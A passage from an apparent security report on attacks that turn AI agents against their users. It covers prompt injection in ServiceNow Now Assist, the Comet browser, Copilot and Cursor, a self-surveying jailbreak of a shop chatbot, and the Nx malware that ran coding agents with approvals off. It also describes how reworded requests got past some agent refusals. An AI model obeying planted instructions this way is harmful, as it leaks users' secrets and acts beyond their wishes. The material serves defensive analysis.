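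### A prompt that surveys its own surroundings

In these tests a person asked the questions, read the answers and decided what to do next. An attacker can also write a single message that tells the model to do all of this itself. In August 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi tested such a message in *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*, along with an attack that needed no survey.

Cohen and colleagues attacked an email assistant without first surveying it. They already knew each step it would take, so they could plan the attack in advance. The assistant checked each draft reply for safety and rewrote any that failed. They sent it an email that made every draft fail, so it kept rewriting indefinitely and running up charges.

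Their other target was an online shop's chatbot, which turned customers' requests into database commands. This time the attacker was a customer who knew nothing about how the chatbot worked. His message contained a jailbreak followed by a series of general questions, none of them about shops. It directed the model to work out what application it was part of, find what was valuable there, list some harmful actions, choose one and carry it out. The model correctly identified the shop and wrote a command that cut every price by 10%. The application ran the command because its developers had let a chatbot meant for finding products change the product table.

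The model was less reliable about what the shop's database held. The database had one table of products and another of customers' balances, names, addresses and phone numbers. The model listed some of these, but also credit card numbers, private messages and medical records, which were in neither table. Much of the list reads like a guess at what a large website might hold, though Cohen and colleagues present it as proof that the model could identify the assets. The invented items did not affect this attack, because the prices existed, but they would have misled an attacker who wanted the medical records.

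Brodt and colleagues credit this study with the first explicit reconnaissance by a prompt inside its host application, and it is the only one of the thirty-six cases in their table marked for reconnaissance. The table omits the Copilot Studio, Unit 42 and Cloud Assist tests, so reconnaissance was less rare than the table suggests. Still, most published attacks do without it. Brodt and colleagues explain that the attacker usually writes the hostile text for one particular application and decides the later steps beforehand.

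Researchers are well placed to do this reconnaissance because they can choose a product, open an account, and experiment until they know how it behaves. In one of Bargury's outsider demonstrations, an email made Copilot give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier while still citing a genuine file. To write that email, Bargury first had to work out how search results reach the model and how Copilot attaches references to its answers. He did this by hand, and the finished email contained only the results. A criminal can do the same with a product that thousands of companies use, so leaving out the reconnaissance doesn't make these demonstrations unrealistic.

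A message used to gather information about the system it reaches is more useful when the attacker cannot know which system that will be. Brodt and colleagues give the example of text on a compromised website. Agents that companies build for themselves are another likely target, because an outsider can't buy a copy to practise on. Cohen and colleagues dispute that this secrecy protects developers, and their shop chatbot is a reasonable counterexample, although the researchers built it themselves. Brodt and colleagues found no protection aimed specifically at reconnaissance. Unit 42 recommends stricter instructions and content filters against the three attacks that sought to reveal how its adviser was built, but both are general measures against hostile text. Copilot had been instructed to keep its instructions private, and Bargury still obtained them.

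### What the agent adds to a stolen account

Someone who has taken over an employee's account can already read her mail and search her files. The main argument that an agent makes this intruder much more dangerous is that it speeds up his work. Lazzaro concludes that Copilot drastically increases and speeds up what an intruder can do once inside. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) reports a controlled test that began with one employee's account and ended with control of the chief executive's account and a fraudulent transfer of a quarter of a million dollars. Barracuda, a security company that sells products it says would catch this attack, considers the greatest risk to be how quickly the assistant helps an attacker find sensitive information and choose targets with the victim's existing access.

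But intruders had good tools for this before they had assistants. Programs can reach mail, files, chats and the staff directory in Microsoft 365 through a shared interface called Microsoft Graph. Black Hills Information Security's *Introducing GraphRunner* presents a set of tools that use this interface to explore an organisation from a compromised account. The company, which tests its clients' defences, often gets such accounts by guessing passwords or phishing. Copilot uses the same interface, so an intruder with conventional tools can reach much the same material. Those tools return the actual messages and files, while Copilot returns a summary that may leave something out or contain errors like the medical records in the shop.

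The agent's advantage therefore seems largest in work that requires reading. A conventional program can quickly copy ten thousand emails, but the attacker then has to find the three that mention a pending payment, and imitating how the victim writes to each of her colleagues would take even longer. An agent adds little for an intruder who only wants every file containing the word "password". It would be easy to measure the difference by giving two testers the same account, one with Copilot and one without, and comparing what they found in an hour, but Bargury's demonstrations include no tester without Copilot. Real attacks provide some indirect evidence. GTG-1002 used an agent to survey its targets' networks, and the Nx malware had coding agents search for valuable files. The attackers evidently thought the agents were worth using, though neither case involved searching a stolen office account.

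Using the agent might also leave fewer traces. Schwartz reports that, according to Bargury, attackers could search for and remove data through Copilot without producing logs. Bargury acknowledged that Microsoft's monitoring might detect an unusual number of conversations, but not a single well-prepared message. By July 2025, according to Office 365 for IT Pros, administrators could retrieve records of Copilot's conversations but would hardly know what to look for. An intruder's question about next week's payments looks much like one from the employee. The attacker's advantage depends on what Microsoft chooses to record and may not last.

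The comparison with ordinary search applies only to an attacker who already has an account. The people who emailed the Copilot Studio agent and sent the text that appeared in the Cloud Assist logs had no account, and could not have searched the company's records without the agent.

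## Agents made to use other people's access

An outsider whose text reaches an agent can use the access the agent's user already has. Suppose a support worker has connected an assistant to her company's ticket system. The assistant's maker stores the access token and sends it with each request to read or change a ticket.

An attacker can abuse this arrangement in three ways. He can give the model a task, so that the agent uses the worker's access rights for him. He can get the agent to reveal a password, login code or key, and then log in himself. Or he can steal the token from the company that stores it, without interacting with the model.

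### An administrator's rights in ServiceNow

Many large organisations run their help desks on ServiceNow, where employees file tickets and support staff deal with them. Its Now Assist agents can summarise tickets, sort them and change records. In November 2025 AppOmni, a company that sells security for online business software, showed how an employee with almost no access rights could make these agents use an administrator's access rights.

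Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research, created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. An administrator then asked a Now Assist agent to deal with the ticket. The agent's job was to read and categorise tickets, so it recruited a second agent that could create and update records. Together they read a ticket the user was not allowed to open and copied its contents into his own ticket, where he could see them.

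ServiceNow's access rules would have stopped that user from opening the ticket himself. But Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of whoever started the conversation, and the administrator had started this one. The agents were confused deputies, using her authority to follow the instructions of the person who wrote the ticket. In further tests, Costello got an agent to make a malicious user an administrator and, where email was enabled, to send records outside the company. The promotion is more serious because the attacker keeps his new rights after the conversation ends and no longer needs the agent.

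Three default settings let the agents work together. First, the underlying model had to support "agent discovery", which lets one agent find and call another without a developer linking them. Both models that customers could choose supported it. Second, the agents had to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically put all agents on the same chat channel into one team. Third, each agent had to be marked as discoverable, which happened by default when someone published it. An administrator who published a harmless ticket sorter and a powerful record editor to one channel had therefore connected them, perhaps without knowing it. The attack also required tools that ran without asking the user to approve each action. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout the tests.

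ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello also told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow's position has some merit. Agents that can call on each other finish tasks that one agent could not, and running an agent with its user's rights is usually more cautious than giving it broad rights of its own. Customers could also change the settings. But according to AppOmni, most administrators did not know about the mechanism connecting the agents, so they could hardly be expected to configure it safely.

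ServiceNow did treat another flaw in its AI products, CVE-2025-12420, as a bug. The flaw let someone with no account impersonate a user and do whatever that user could do. The Hacker News (2026) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that ServiceNow deployed a fix on 30 October 2025. A victim might find it hard to tell the two attacks apart, since both carry out a stranger's wishes under the victim's name. But the impersonation flaw caused ServiceNow's software to misidentify the user, whereas in Costello's test the software identified the administrator correctly, so there was no faulty identity check to repair.

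AppOmni had a commercial interest in the finding, since on 19 November 2025 it announced a product that monitors Now Assist agents for this kind of attack. But ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, and the dispute is only about whether to call it a flaw.

### Browsers that are already logged in

Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can open pages, click and type for users inside their logged-in sessions. In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, showed how a stranger could use those sessions. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar assistant.

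In their demonstration, a user opens a Reddit discussion and presses a button to have Comet summarise it. One comment contains instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks it. Comet follows the instructions without further input from her. It opens her Perplexity account page and reads her email address, then starts a login that makes Perplexity email her a one-time code. It reads the code in Gmail, where she is already logged in, and posts the address and code as a public reply to the comment. The attacker can then use them to take over her Perplexity account.

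Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another. For example, a script on a forum page can't read the email open in the next tab. Comet's assistant opened Gmail itself, as the user might have done, and brought the one-time code back to the forum. The forum page never accessed Gmail, so the policy wasn't broken in the usual sense. Chaikin and Sahib conclude that the policy is effectively useless once an assistant follows instructions from a page.

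Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity put in a first fix two days later, but a retest the next day showed it was incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. Brave disclosed it publicly on 20 August, then tested again and found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped attacks of this kind.

Other browsers had the same weakness. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several of them, including some that leaked data from one site to another, and compares them to website attacks that developers had spent years learning to prevent. In March 2026 Zenity disclosed a new group of attacks called PleaseFix. Perplexity had fixed the flaws in its browser before publication, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it also added stricter confirmation for sensitive actions and let companies disable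 the agent on chosen sites. The Cloud Security Alliance describes later demonstrations of PleaseFix against five browsers at the 2026 Black Hat conference. In one, a single request to Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, to summarise an inbox let an attacker steal the user's Gmail messages, share her Google Drive and take over her Slack, X and Claude accounts.

### One agent joining separate accounts

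A person can have accounts on several services that exchange no data with each other. Connecting those accounts to one agent removes that separation. Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg (2025) call this weakness IdentityMesh in their paper *IdentityMesh*. They work for Lasso Security, which sells protection for agents, and published the paper in July, a few weeks before Brave's demonstration.

The main scenario concerns Lea, who answers customers' questions. Her AI assistant is connected to the ticket system, the company's Notion documents and Slack conversations, and GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss faults. A stranger puts hidden instructions in the public contact form, which creates a ticket containing them. Lea asks her assistant to process the latest tickets and prepare replies. It reads the ticket, searches Notion and Slack for internal information and publishes what it finds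 on GitHub. The assistant uses Lea's account on each service, and the services allow its actions.

None of these services would be enough for the theft by itself. The ticket system accepts text from strangers but may hold few secrets. The secrets are in Notion, which has no contact form, and the public GitHub page lets the stranger read the results. Willison's three conditions for data theft are met only when one agent can use all the accounts. A security team that reviews each connection separately could approve every one without noticing the risk of combining them.

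In another scenario, a company's support agent reads a bug report from outside and posts a link from it in a company-wide Slack channel. Employees who would be wary of a stranger's link have more reason to trust one from the agent that reports bugs every day. The attacker misuses the agent's identity and doesn't need to steal its user's secrets. In a third scenario, Comet reads instructions on a GitHub page, copies the user's latest email from Gmail and posts it as a comment.

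IdentityMesh, which Lanyado and colleagues call a critical vulnerability, is a pattern that appears wherever an agent with several accounts reads hostile text, and no single supplier can patch it. They give no figures for how often the attacks work. They propose, among other remedies, giving each agent one narrow identity. They concede that this would not always help and cite Lea's case, since an assistant that answers customers from internal documents needs access to both the customers and the documents.

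### Secrets that open an account

Until the last step of the Comet demonstration, the attacker depended on the assistant and the user's session. Once he had the login code, he could enter the account from his own computer, and the user could no longer stop him by closing the browser.

Rehberger had shown an earlier version of this with Microsoft 365 Copilot. In that flaw, which preceded EchoLeak, Copilot used invisible characters to hide stolen data in a link. His *Microsoft Copilot* (Embrace The Red, August 2024) gives the full account. In one test, the planted text told Copilot to search the user's mailbox for messages from Slack containing login codes, and Copilot ran the search without asking the user.

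To use the stolen code, an attacker would have had to start a login at Slack, wait for the code to arrive in the victim's mailbox, and hope that she consulted Copilot and clicked the link before the code expired. Rehberger showed that the code could be stolen but did not demonstrate a completed break-in at Slack. The Comet attack removed most of the difficulty because the assistant requested the code itself and posted it without a second click.

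Rehberger reported the invisible characters to Microsoft on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. It opened an internal case only after he combined them with the other steps to demonstrate a theft of sales figures. After the fix, Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links, but Microsoft did not answer when he asked what it had changed. Attackers later used the invisible characters in ordinary phishing messages, which Microsoft reported in September 2026 after a search for hidden prompt injections found them.

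Programmers often keep access keys, which can last much longer than a login code, in files on their computers that a coding agent can read. In August 2025 Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs showed how an outsider could use Cursor, a popular coding tool, to obtain these keys. She connected Cursor to Jira, which programmers use to track work. Many companies automatically copy customers' support requests into Jira, so an outsider could get text into a ticket by sending an email.

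In her first ticket, Simakov asked for keys too openly, and Cursor refused, saying it should not expose sensitive data. She reworded the request to avoid mentioning keys, and Cursor found an access token in the project's files. In a second test, she placed dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud service elsewhere on the computer. Cursor rejected several attempts to get them before one succeeded. A setting meant to protect files outside the project was switched on, but it did not stop Cursor from reading them.

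Both thefts depended on auto-run, a mode in which Cursor acts without asking for approval. Simakov says this configuration is common because approving every step is exhausting. She had switched auto-run off as a precaution in the second test, so Cursor prepared to send the dummy credentials but stopped at the approval step. Cursor's developers called the danger "a known issue" and advised users to connect only to trusted content and to keep the agent from reading sensitive files.

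Limiting the agent's own accounts would not have helped here. Cursor could read a key to Amazon's service from a file without having any permissions on the service itself. Whoever had the key could use everything it gave access to, and only replacing the key would have ended their access. In the Nx compromise, malware also took tokens from programmers' computers, but there the malware started the coding agents itself.

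### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, talked to visitors on companies' websites and passed promising ones on to sales staff. It worked best when connected to a company's other systems, especially Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records. The connections used OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask a user to let one program access another. Each customer approved the connection, and Drift held the resulting access tokens.

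The intrusion began months before anyone used those tokens. According to the notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, dates the start to 22 March. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. After exploring the Salesloft and Drift systems, the intruder entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for Drift customers' connections. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that investigators did not know how the intruder had got into the GitHub account.

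Google analyst Tyler McLellan explains in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that one token stolen from Salesloft gave the intruder access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The intruder used a program to repeat the theft at one organisation after another. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates this part of the campaign from 8 August to at least 18 August. The stolen material included customer accounts, sales opportunities, user details and support cases. The intruder searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake, so Larsen and colleagues believe the main aim was to get credentials.

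The most detailed account from a victim comes from Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it. The intruder logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August with the stolen credential and listed the kinds of records it held. Over the next two days, the intruder studied how support cases were organised, counted accounts and users, and checked how much data they could request at a time. They came back on 16 August to count the cases. The next day they switched to another server, copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, and then deleted the export job. The reconnaissance was careful, and nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that a language model did any of it.

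Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected by the breach, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number" of customers. By September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that they were affected, according to The Hacker News. The number that lost data probably lies between 22 and 700, since Google was estimating exposure and some affected companies may not have come forward.

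Salesloft at first said the theft had affected only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google reported that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce records were untouched but one of its email accounts had been exposed through Drift Email.

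On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, and Google said the attacks stopped then. Some customers had connected other services to Drift with keys they managed themselves, which Salesloft could not cancel. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September, after changing passwords and tokens and tightening access. In March 2026 it announced that it would gradually retire Drift.

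The data theft is confirmed, but the public accounts give less evidence of what the intruder did with the data. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen support cases, where customers had pasted them into messages. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use. As of late August, Mandiant had not found further use of the stolen credentials in its investigations. Cloudflare still expected the intruder to use the information for later attacks.

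### A login page built with Copilot Studio

Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish*, published on 20 October 2025, shows how an attacker can use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to trick a person into giving up a token. The attacker builds an agent and sends the victim a link to it. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft address, and the page looks much like Microsoft's own Copilot.

The victim presses the login button and reaches a consent screen for an application the attacker registered. If she accepts, Microsoft issues a token that lets the application act for her, for example by reading and sending her email. The agent receives the token, and a step the attacker added to the login procedure forwards it to him. The victim can keep talking to the agent as usual.

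Microsoft's consent rules limited who could fall victim. To trick an ordinary employee, an attacker already needed an account in the same organisation to register an internal application. An outsider could target certain administrators, because they can approve requests from any application. Microsoft had tightened its default rules in July 2025 and announced a further change for late October that would close most of the remaining gaps for ordinary employees, but not for these administrators. Datadog demonstrated CoPhish on a live product using a test account.

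### Why "hijacked agents" is a misleading count

In CoPhish, the attacker owns the Copilot Studio agent, which does what he built it to do. Microsoft described the method as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people, which is more accurate than TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*. CyberScoop's headline is similarly imprecise in linking the Salesforce thefts to a "third-party AI agent". *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) more precisely describes the theft as carried out with tokens that the Drift agent used. In Google's and Salesloft's accounts, the intruder went through GitHub and Amazon's cloud and never sent Drift's model a message.

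The attacks on Now Assist, Comet, Copilot and Cursor were all demonstrations. The Drift attack, which relied on stolen tokens, affected as many as 700 organisations. Grouping it with the demonstrations could lead readers to conclude wrongly that criminals had already fooled agents on a huge scale. AppOmni's security chief, Cory Michal, told CyberScoop that the abuse of OAuth tokens had long been a blind spot for most companies.

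Drift is still relevant to agent security. An agent becomes more useful with every account its users connect, so a company that runs agents for many customers collects a large store of tokens. An intruder who reaches that store gets access to all those customers without attacking each one separately. The tokens may also allow far more than the agent's job seems to require. Visitors to Cloudflare's website used Drift to contact the company, yet its token was enough to copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases. Excessive permissions would be just as dangerous if an attacker deceived the model instead of stealing the token. CoPhish also shows that users can't tell who built an agent from the fact that it is hosted at a Microsoft address.

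### What the logs show

An investigator looking for the attack on Now Assist would find an administrator's session reading one ticket and updating another, both of which she was allowed to do. Attacks through Comet are even harder to spot, because the requests come from the user's own browser and usual network address. Zenity, announcing PleaseFix on Business Wire, described such actions as taking place within "a legitimate, authenticated session". A monitoring system has no failed login or unfamiliar device to flag.

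The sequence of actions looks wrong because an agent doesn't need to open Gmail to summarise a Reddit discussion, or to copy another ticket into the one it is sorting. To spot this, an investigator needs a record of what the user asked for and of which tools the agent then called, and AppOmni recommends comparing the two. A service that logs only its own part of the events can't make the comparison, because Gmail, for example, has no record of what the user asked Comet to do.

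When an agent leaks a secret, the evidence is split between the agent's activity and the logs of the service where the attacker uses the secret. Cursor reads a file and makes a web request, both routine for a coding agent. The break-in appears later in the other service's logs, as access with a valid key. That service may flag an unfamiliar address, but its logs contain nothing that leads back to the ticket. If the attacker uses a one-time code, the login may look safer than most because it has passed an extra check.

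The Drift intruder left clearer traces. Drift's own connections came from a known list of network addresses, and Salesloft told customers to suspect any other address that used a Drift token. The intruder had connected from rented cloud servers and through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Yet Cloudflare learned of the theft only on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft informed it. Cloudflare says companies often find it difficult to capture logs of traffic between two outside suppliers. The intruder removed the main evidence by deleting the export job, but Cloudflare used other surviving logs to reconstruct the intruder's actions almost to the second.

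In CoPhish, Microsoft's servers send the token to the attacker, so the victim's web traffic shows no connection to him. Datadog Security Labs advises companies to monitor their logs for users consenting to applications and for changes to a Copilot Studio agent's login procedure. If the attacker built the agent in his own organisation, the login change is recorded in his logs, and the victim's company has only the record of consent, which looks legitimate because the victim did press "Accept".

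## Malware that ran the victim's own coding agent

The Drift intruder stole access tokens from a company that held them for its customers. Programmers keep similar tokens on their own computers, and in August 2025 an attacker collected them from more than a thousand people by tampering with Nx, a free tool for building and testing large software projects. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they install from a source they trust. Attackers had targeted programmers this way before, but this malware also looked for AI coding agents on each machine and used them to find files worth stealing.

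The malware posted the data it stole publicly on GitHub, so security companies could count how often the agents had done what the attacker wanted, which is rarely possible in a real incident.

### How the attacker got the publishing token

Programmers install Nx about six million times a week from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, according to the Nx team's post-mortem, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025). Anyone with the team's npm token could publish a new version under the Nx name. The team kept the token on GitHub and intended only the automated job that publishes releases to use it.

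The attacker reached that job through another one. On 21 August the team added a job that checked the titles of proposed code changes, which any outsider could submit. By mistake, the job could run part of a title as a command, with permission to alter the Nx repository. Someone described the mistake on X that evening. The next afternoon the team removed the job from the main copy of the code, believing this was enough, but older copies in the same repository still contained it. On 24 August the attacker submitted a change that the team believes targeted one of those copies. Its title made the checking job start the publishing job with altered code, which sent the attacker the npm token. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reproduces the team's hour-by-hour advisory.

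No language model was involved, but the checking job was a confused deputy, like the Now Assist agents. Its flaw can be fully fixed, unlike theirs.

The attacker published the first tampered packages at 6:32 pm US Eastern time on 26 August. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, counts 19 malicious versions of eight packages, released within about two hours. The tampered versions lacked the signed record of origin that genuine recent versions of Nx carried, but npm still allowed people to install them. Users raised the alarm at 8:30 pm, a member of the Nx team noticed at 9:58, and npm removed most of the packages at 10:44. Two of the eight stayed available until the next morning.

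Some victims had not chosen to install Nx. The Nx team also made Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code, and many versions downloaded the latest Nx just to check its version number. Opening the editor during those four hours could be enough to run the malware. The team has since stopped the extension from downloading Nx for this check. It also replaced its npm token with a publishing method that needs no stored token, and a person now has to approve each release.

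### Two searches on each machine

The malware, which Google calls QUIETVAULT, ran as soon as npm had installed the package, but only on Linux and macOS. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) classifies it as a credential stealer seen in real operations.

The malware first searched with ordinary code, copying the user's GitHub and npm tokens and the machine's environment variables. Programmers often put passwords and keys in environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. The malware didn't need a model for this search because the tokens and variables are in predictable places.

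For the second search, the malware checked whether the user had Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Amazon's Q, three coding agents that run from a command line. If it found one, it started the agent with the usual requests for approval switched off and asked it to list files that might contain something valuable. The agent only had to write down where the files were, and the malware collected them afterwards.

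The agent saved the attacker from having to supply a model, though it gave the malware no new access. PROMPTSTEAL, which Google says the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine, had to query a model on the hosting service Hugging Face, probably with stolen tokens. The Nx attacker relied on agents that the victims had already installed and connected to their own accounts. The attack therefore depended on each victim's setup, and *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that problems with credit, logins and configuration often interfered with it.

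The malware then created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded everything there, in an encoding anyone could reverse. It did this only if the victim had GitHub's command-line program and the malware could use the account. Wiz thinks the attacker chose this method to avoid running a server that investigators could trace. The malware also altered files that run when a user opens a terminal window, so that the next window would ask for a password and then shut the computer down.

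### The leak and the second wave

GitHub disabled the repositories on the morning of 27 August. *s1ngularity* (2025), Wiz's first report on the attack, puts the exposure at about eight hours, long enough for the attacker and others to copy the contents. Wiz later estimated that the repositories had leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users. Each lost at least a GitHub token, because the malware needed one to create the repository.

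Hiding the repositories did not cancel the leaked GitHub tokens. Almost 90% still worked more than 24 hours later, and almost 80% on the evening of 29 August. GitHub then revoked them in bulk, which left roughly 5% valid. Before that, from the afternoon of 28 August until early the next morning, an automated program had used the tokens to rename victims' private repositories and make them public. A smaller wave on 31 August exposed more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

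The second wave probably did more damage than the first. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches code for leaked credentials, found 82,901 secrets in the newly public repositories, of which 11,168 were valid. Many companies didn't know they were affected because the leak had happened in their employees' accounts. Wiz contacted more than 50 organisations, and the vast majority said they hadn't heard of the problem before.

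### What the agents added

Wiz and GitGuardian both examined the leaked material, and their figures for the agents look contradictory at first.

| | GitGuardian | Wiz |
|---|---|---|
| Victims with a coding agent installed | 33% | About 50% |
| Results of the agent's search | 95 of 366 targeted systems wrote the file list | Files leaked in 250 cases |
| Secrets found | 2,349 distinct, about half still valid, by all methods | Fewer than 100 distinct and valid, in files from the agent's search |
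| Private repositories later made public | 10,767 | More than 6,700 |

Wiz found that about half of the victims had at least one of the three agents, most often Claude. Some of those agents never started because of the setup problems. Claude refused the task in almost a quarter of its interactions. Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. But almost a quarter of Gemini's interactions failed because, by default, it could work only inside the folder where it had been started. In many other cases, with all three tools, the agent searched only the folder containing Nx itself, and the malware collected 14 or 15 harmless Nx files.

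Wiz says the agents succeeded in under a quarter of cases overall, but it does not define a case. The quarter is probably a share of all victims, including those without an agent, because Wiz's sample covered more than a thousand users and it found leaked files in 250 cases. Among victims who had an agent, the share would be closer to half. GitGuardian's success rate of 26% (95 out of 366) counts only systems where the malware had tried to use an agent. On that basis, GitGuardian's rate is much lower than Wiz's.

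Part of the gap may come from timing. GitGuardian published its agent figures on 28 August, during the attack, and Wiz wrote after the activity had died down. GitGuardian drew on its own monitoring of public GitHub, including repositories that GitHub had since deleted, and its count of secrets covers 1,079 repositories that leaked on 27 August. Wiz collected data on a little over half of the 1,700 or more users it knew about, and some of them had run the malware several times, so counts of cases, users and repositories are not interchangeable. Neither company explains why one found agents on a third of machines and the other on half. Both could see only machines whose data had been uploaded successfully.

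These differences matter less for the main comparison, because the agents found only a small share of the valid secrets by either company's count. Their search produced about 20,000 files and fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets, or less than one secret for every 200 files. GitGuardian counted 2,349 secrets, of which about 1,100 still worked, so the agents account for at most about 9% of the valid ones. Wiz itself reports more than 2,000 verified secrets in the whole leak, which would bring the share below 5%. Even these percentages are upper limits on what the agents added, because the malware's ordinary code may have taken some of the same secrets from elsewhere on the machine. They are also rough, because the two companies may have tested the secrets on different days, after owners had cancelled some of them.

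The agents thus added little to the theft. Most of the damage came from the GitHub tokens, which the ordinary code took directly and the attackers later used to open thousands of private repositories. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although the first version of the request targeted digital wallets. The secrets the agents helped find were mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. A low count of these secrets doesn't rule out a serious loss, because an attacker with a single valid cloud key can do a company great harm, and neither Wiz nor GitGuardian ranked the secrets by what they gave access to.

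The agents also had little chance to be useful, because they only had to list files, not understand them. In one of McCarty's tests, Gemini did this by running the computer's standard file-search command, which the malware could have run without any agent. Wiz suggests that the attackers may have used AI for its flexibility and because security software might not recognise something so new. But using AI also added conditions, each of which gave the attack another way to fail.

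GitGuardian calls the agents' refusals "an unintentional but valuable security control". They did help, but they were only one of several obstacles. By Wiz's figures, Claude refused in only about a quarter of its interactions, even though the requests came from malware. Folder limits stopped a similar share of Gemini's interactions, whatever the purpose of the request, an early sign that restricting an agent's permissions can help.

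### How the refusals changed

The attacker changed the request several times while publishing the packages over two hours. Wiz identified three versions in the main Nx package, and McCarty, of the security company Safety, found four across the packages he examined. The first version made it fairly obvious that the search was for wallets and keys. Later versions disguised this with a pretext or by making the search sound routine.

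McCarty ran all four versions on a dedicated Mac, using Claude and Gemini. Claude refused the first version every time, while Gemini carried it out every time. With the later versions, outright refusal was no longer the attacker's main problem. Claude completed some searches, but in others it looked in too few places and returned an empty list. Gemini did worse than it had with the first version, mostly because of limits on which folders it could use. Making the request look more innocent therefore did not steadily improve the results, and a change that helped with one agent could hurt with the other.

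McCarty's copy of Claude accepted the second version, but Wiz found that a pretext introduced in that version led to refusals on victims' machines. The victims' data is better evidence of what happened in the attack, since McCarty used one computer and repeated each test only a few times. His repetitions did show that the same request to the same agent on the same machine could succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse again.

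McCarty's file counts need similar caution. In one run, Claude listed more than 180,000 files that he describes as having potential credentials, but the agent had chosen them by name and type. Wiz's ratio of one valid secret to 200 or more files gives a better idea of how many valid secrets such a list might contain.

McCarty concludes that the attacker had not tested the later versions properly and was experimenting on real victims. The timing supports this, since the last three versions came out about 20 minutes apart. At least one of them almost never worked on McCarty's machine.

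### From one token to a company's cloud

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes how an intruder used a stolen GitHub token to gain further access at one victim, an unnamed company. Google tracks the intruder as UNC6426. Mandiant, which also investigated the Drift theft, handled the break-in.

The infection began when an employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension. The extension triggered an update, QUIETVAULT ran, and the employee's GitHub token soon appeared in a public repository. Someone first used the token to enter the company's GitHub account later that day. Two days after the infection, UNC6426 was exploring the account with a program for extracting secrets from automated build systems, and obtained a service account's credentials.

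The company had set up its Amazon cloud to trust its build jobs on GitHub, which is common and normally good practice. When a job needs to install new software, Amazon issues it a temporary key, so nobody has to store a permanent one. On the third day, UNC6426 used the service account to obtain such a key. The key carried far more permissions than the job required, including permission to create new roles, and the intruder created one with full administrator rights. UNC6426 had gone from the stolen token to control of the cloud account in less than 72 hours.

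UNC6426 then copied stored files, shut down servers and databases the company was using, and decrypted application keys. It also renamed the company's internal repositories in the same style as the second wave and made them public. The company noticed the activity three days after the infection and quickly removed the intruder. This is the most serious case described in detail that investigators have traced to the Nx packages.

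UNC6426 may not be the group that tampered with Nx. Google attributes the tampering to an unknown group, and the token had been public, so others could have found it. The matching repository names suggest a connection, but a copycat could have used them.

UNC6426 would probably have got just as far in this break-in if the employee had never installed a coding agent. Google Cloud writes in its summary that the attackers used language models to automate the theft of credentials and the move to full control of the cloud, but its detailed account supports much less. There, QUIETVAULT used the agent on the employee's machine in an "attempt" to list files, and Google doesn't say whether the attempt worked. In a diagram, Google goes further and says that AI "assisted" in finding files of interest. But the malware's ordinary code took GitHub tokens without the agent, and nothing in Google's description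 of the following days involves a model. The attackers needed a working token, a build system that held further credentials, and a cloud role with too much authority.

### The tampered Amazon Q extension

Six weeks before the Nx attack, someone tried to turn a coding agent against its users by tampering with the agent's software. Amazon develops the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code in a public repository. On 13 July 2025, an outsider got malicious code into version 1.84 of the extension, according to TechRadar's *Hacker adds potentially catastrophic prompt to Amazon's AI coding service*.

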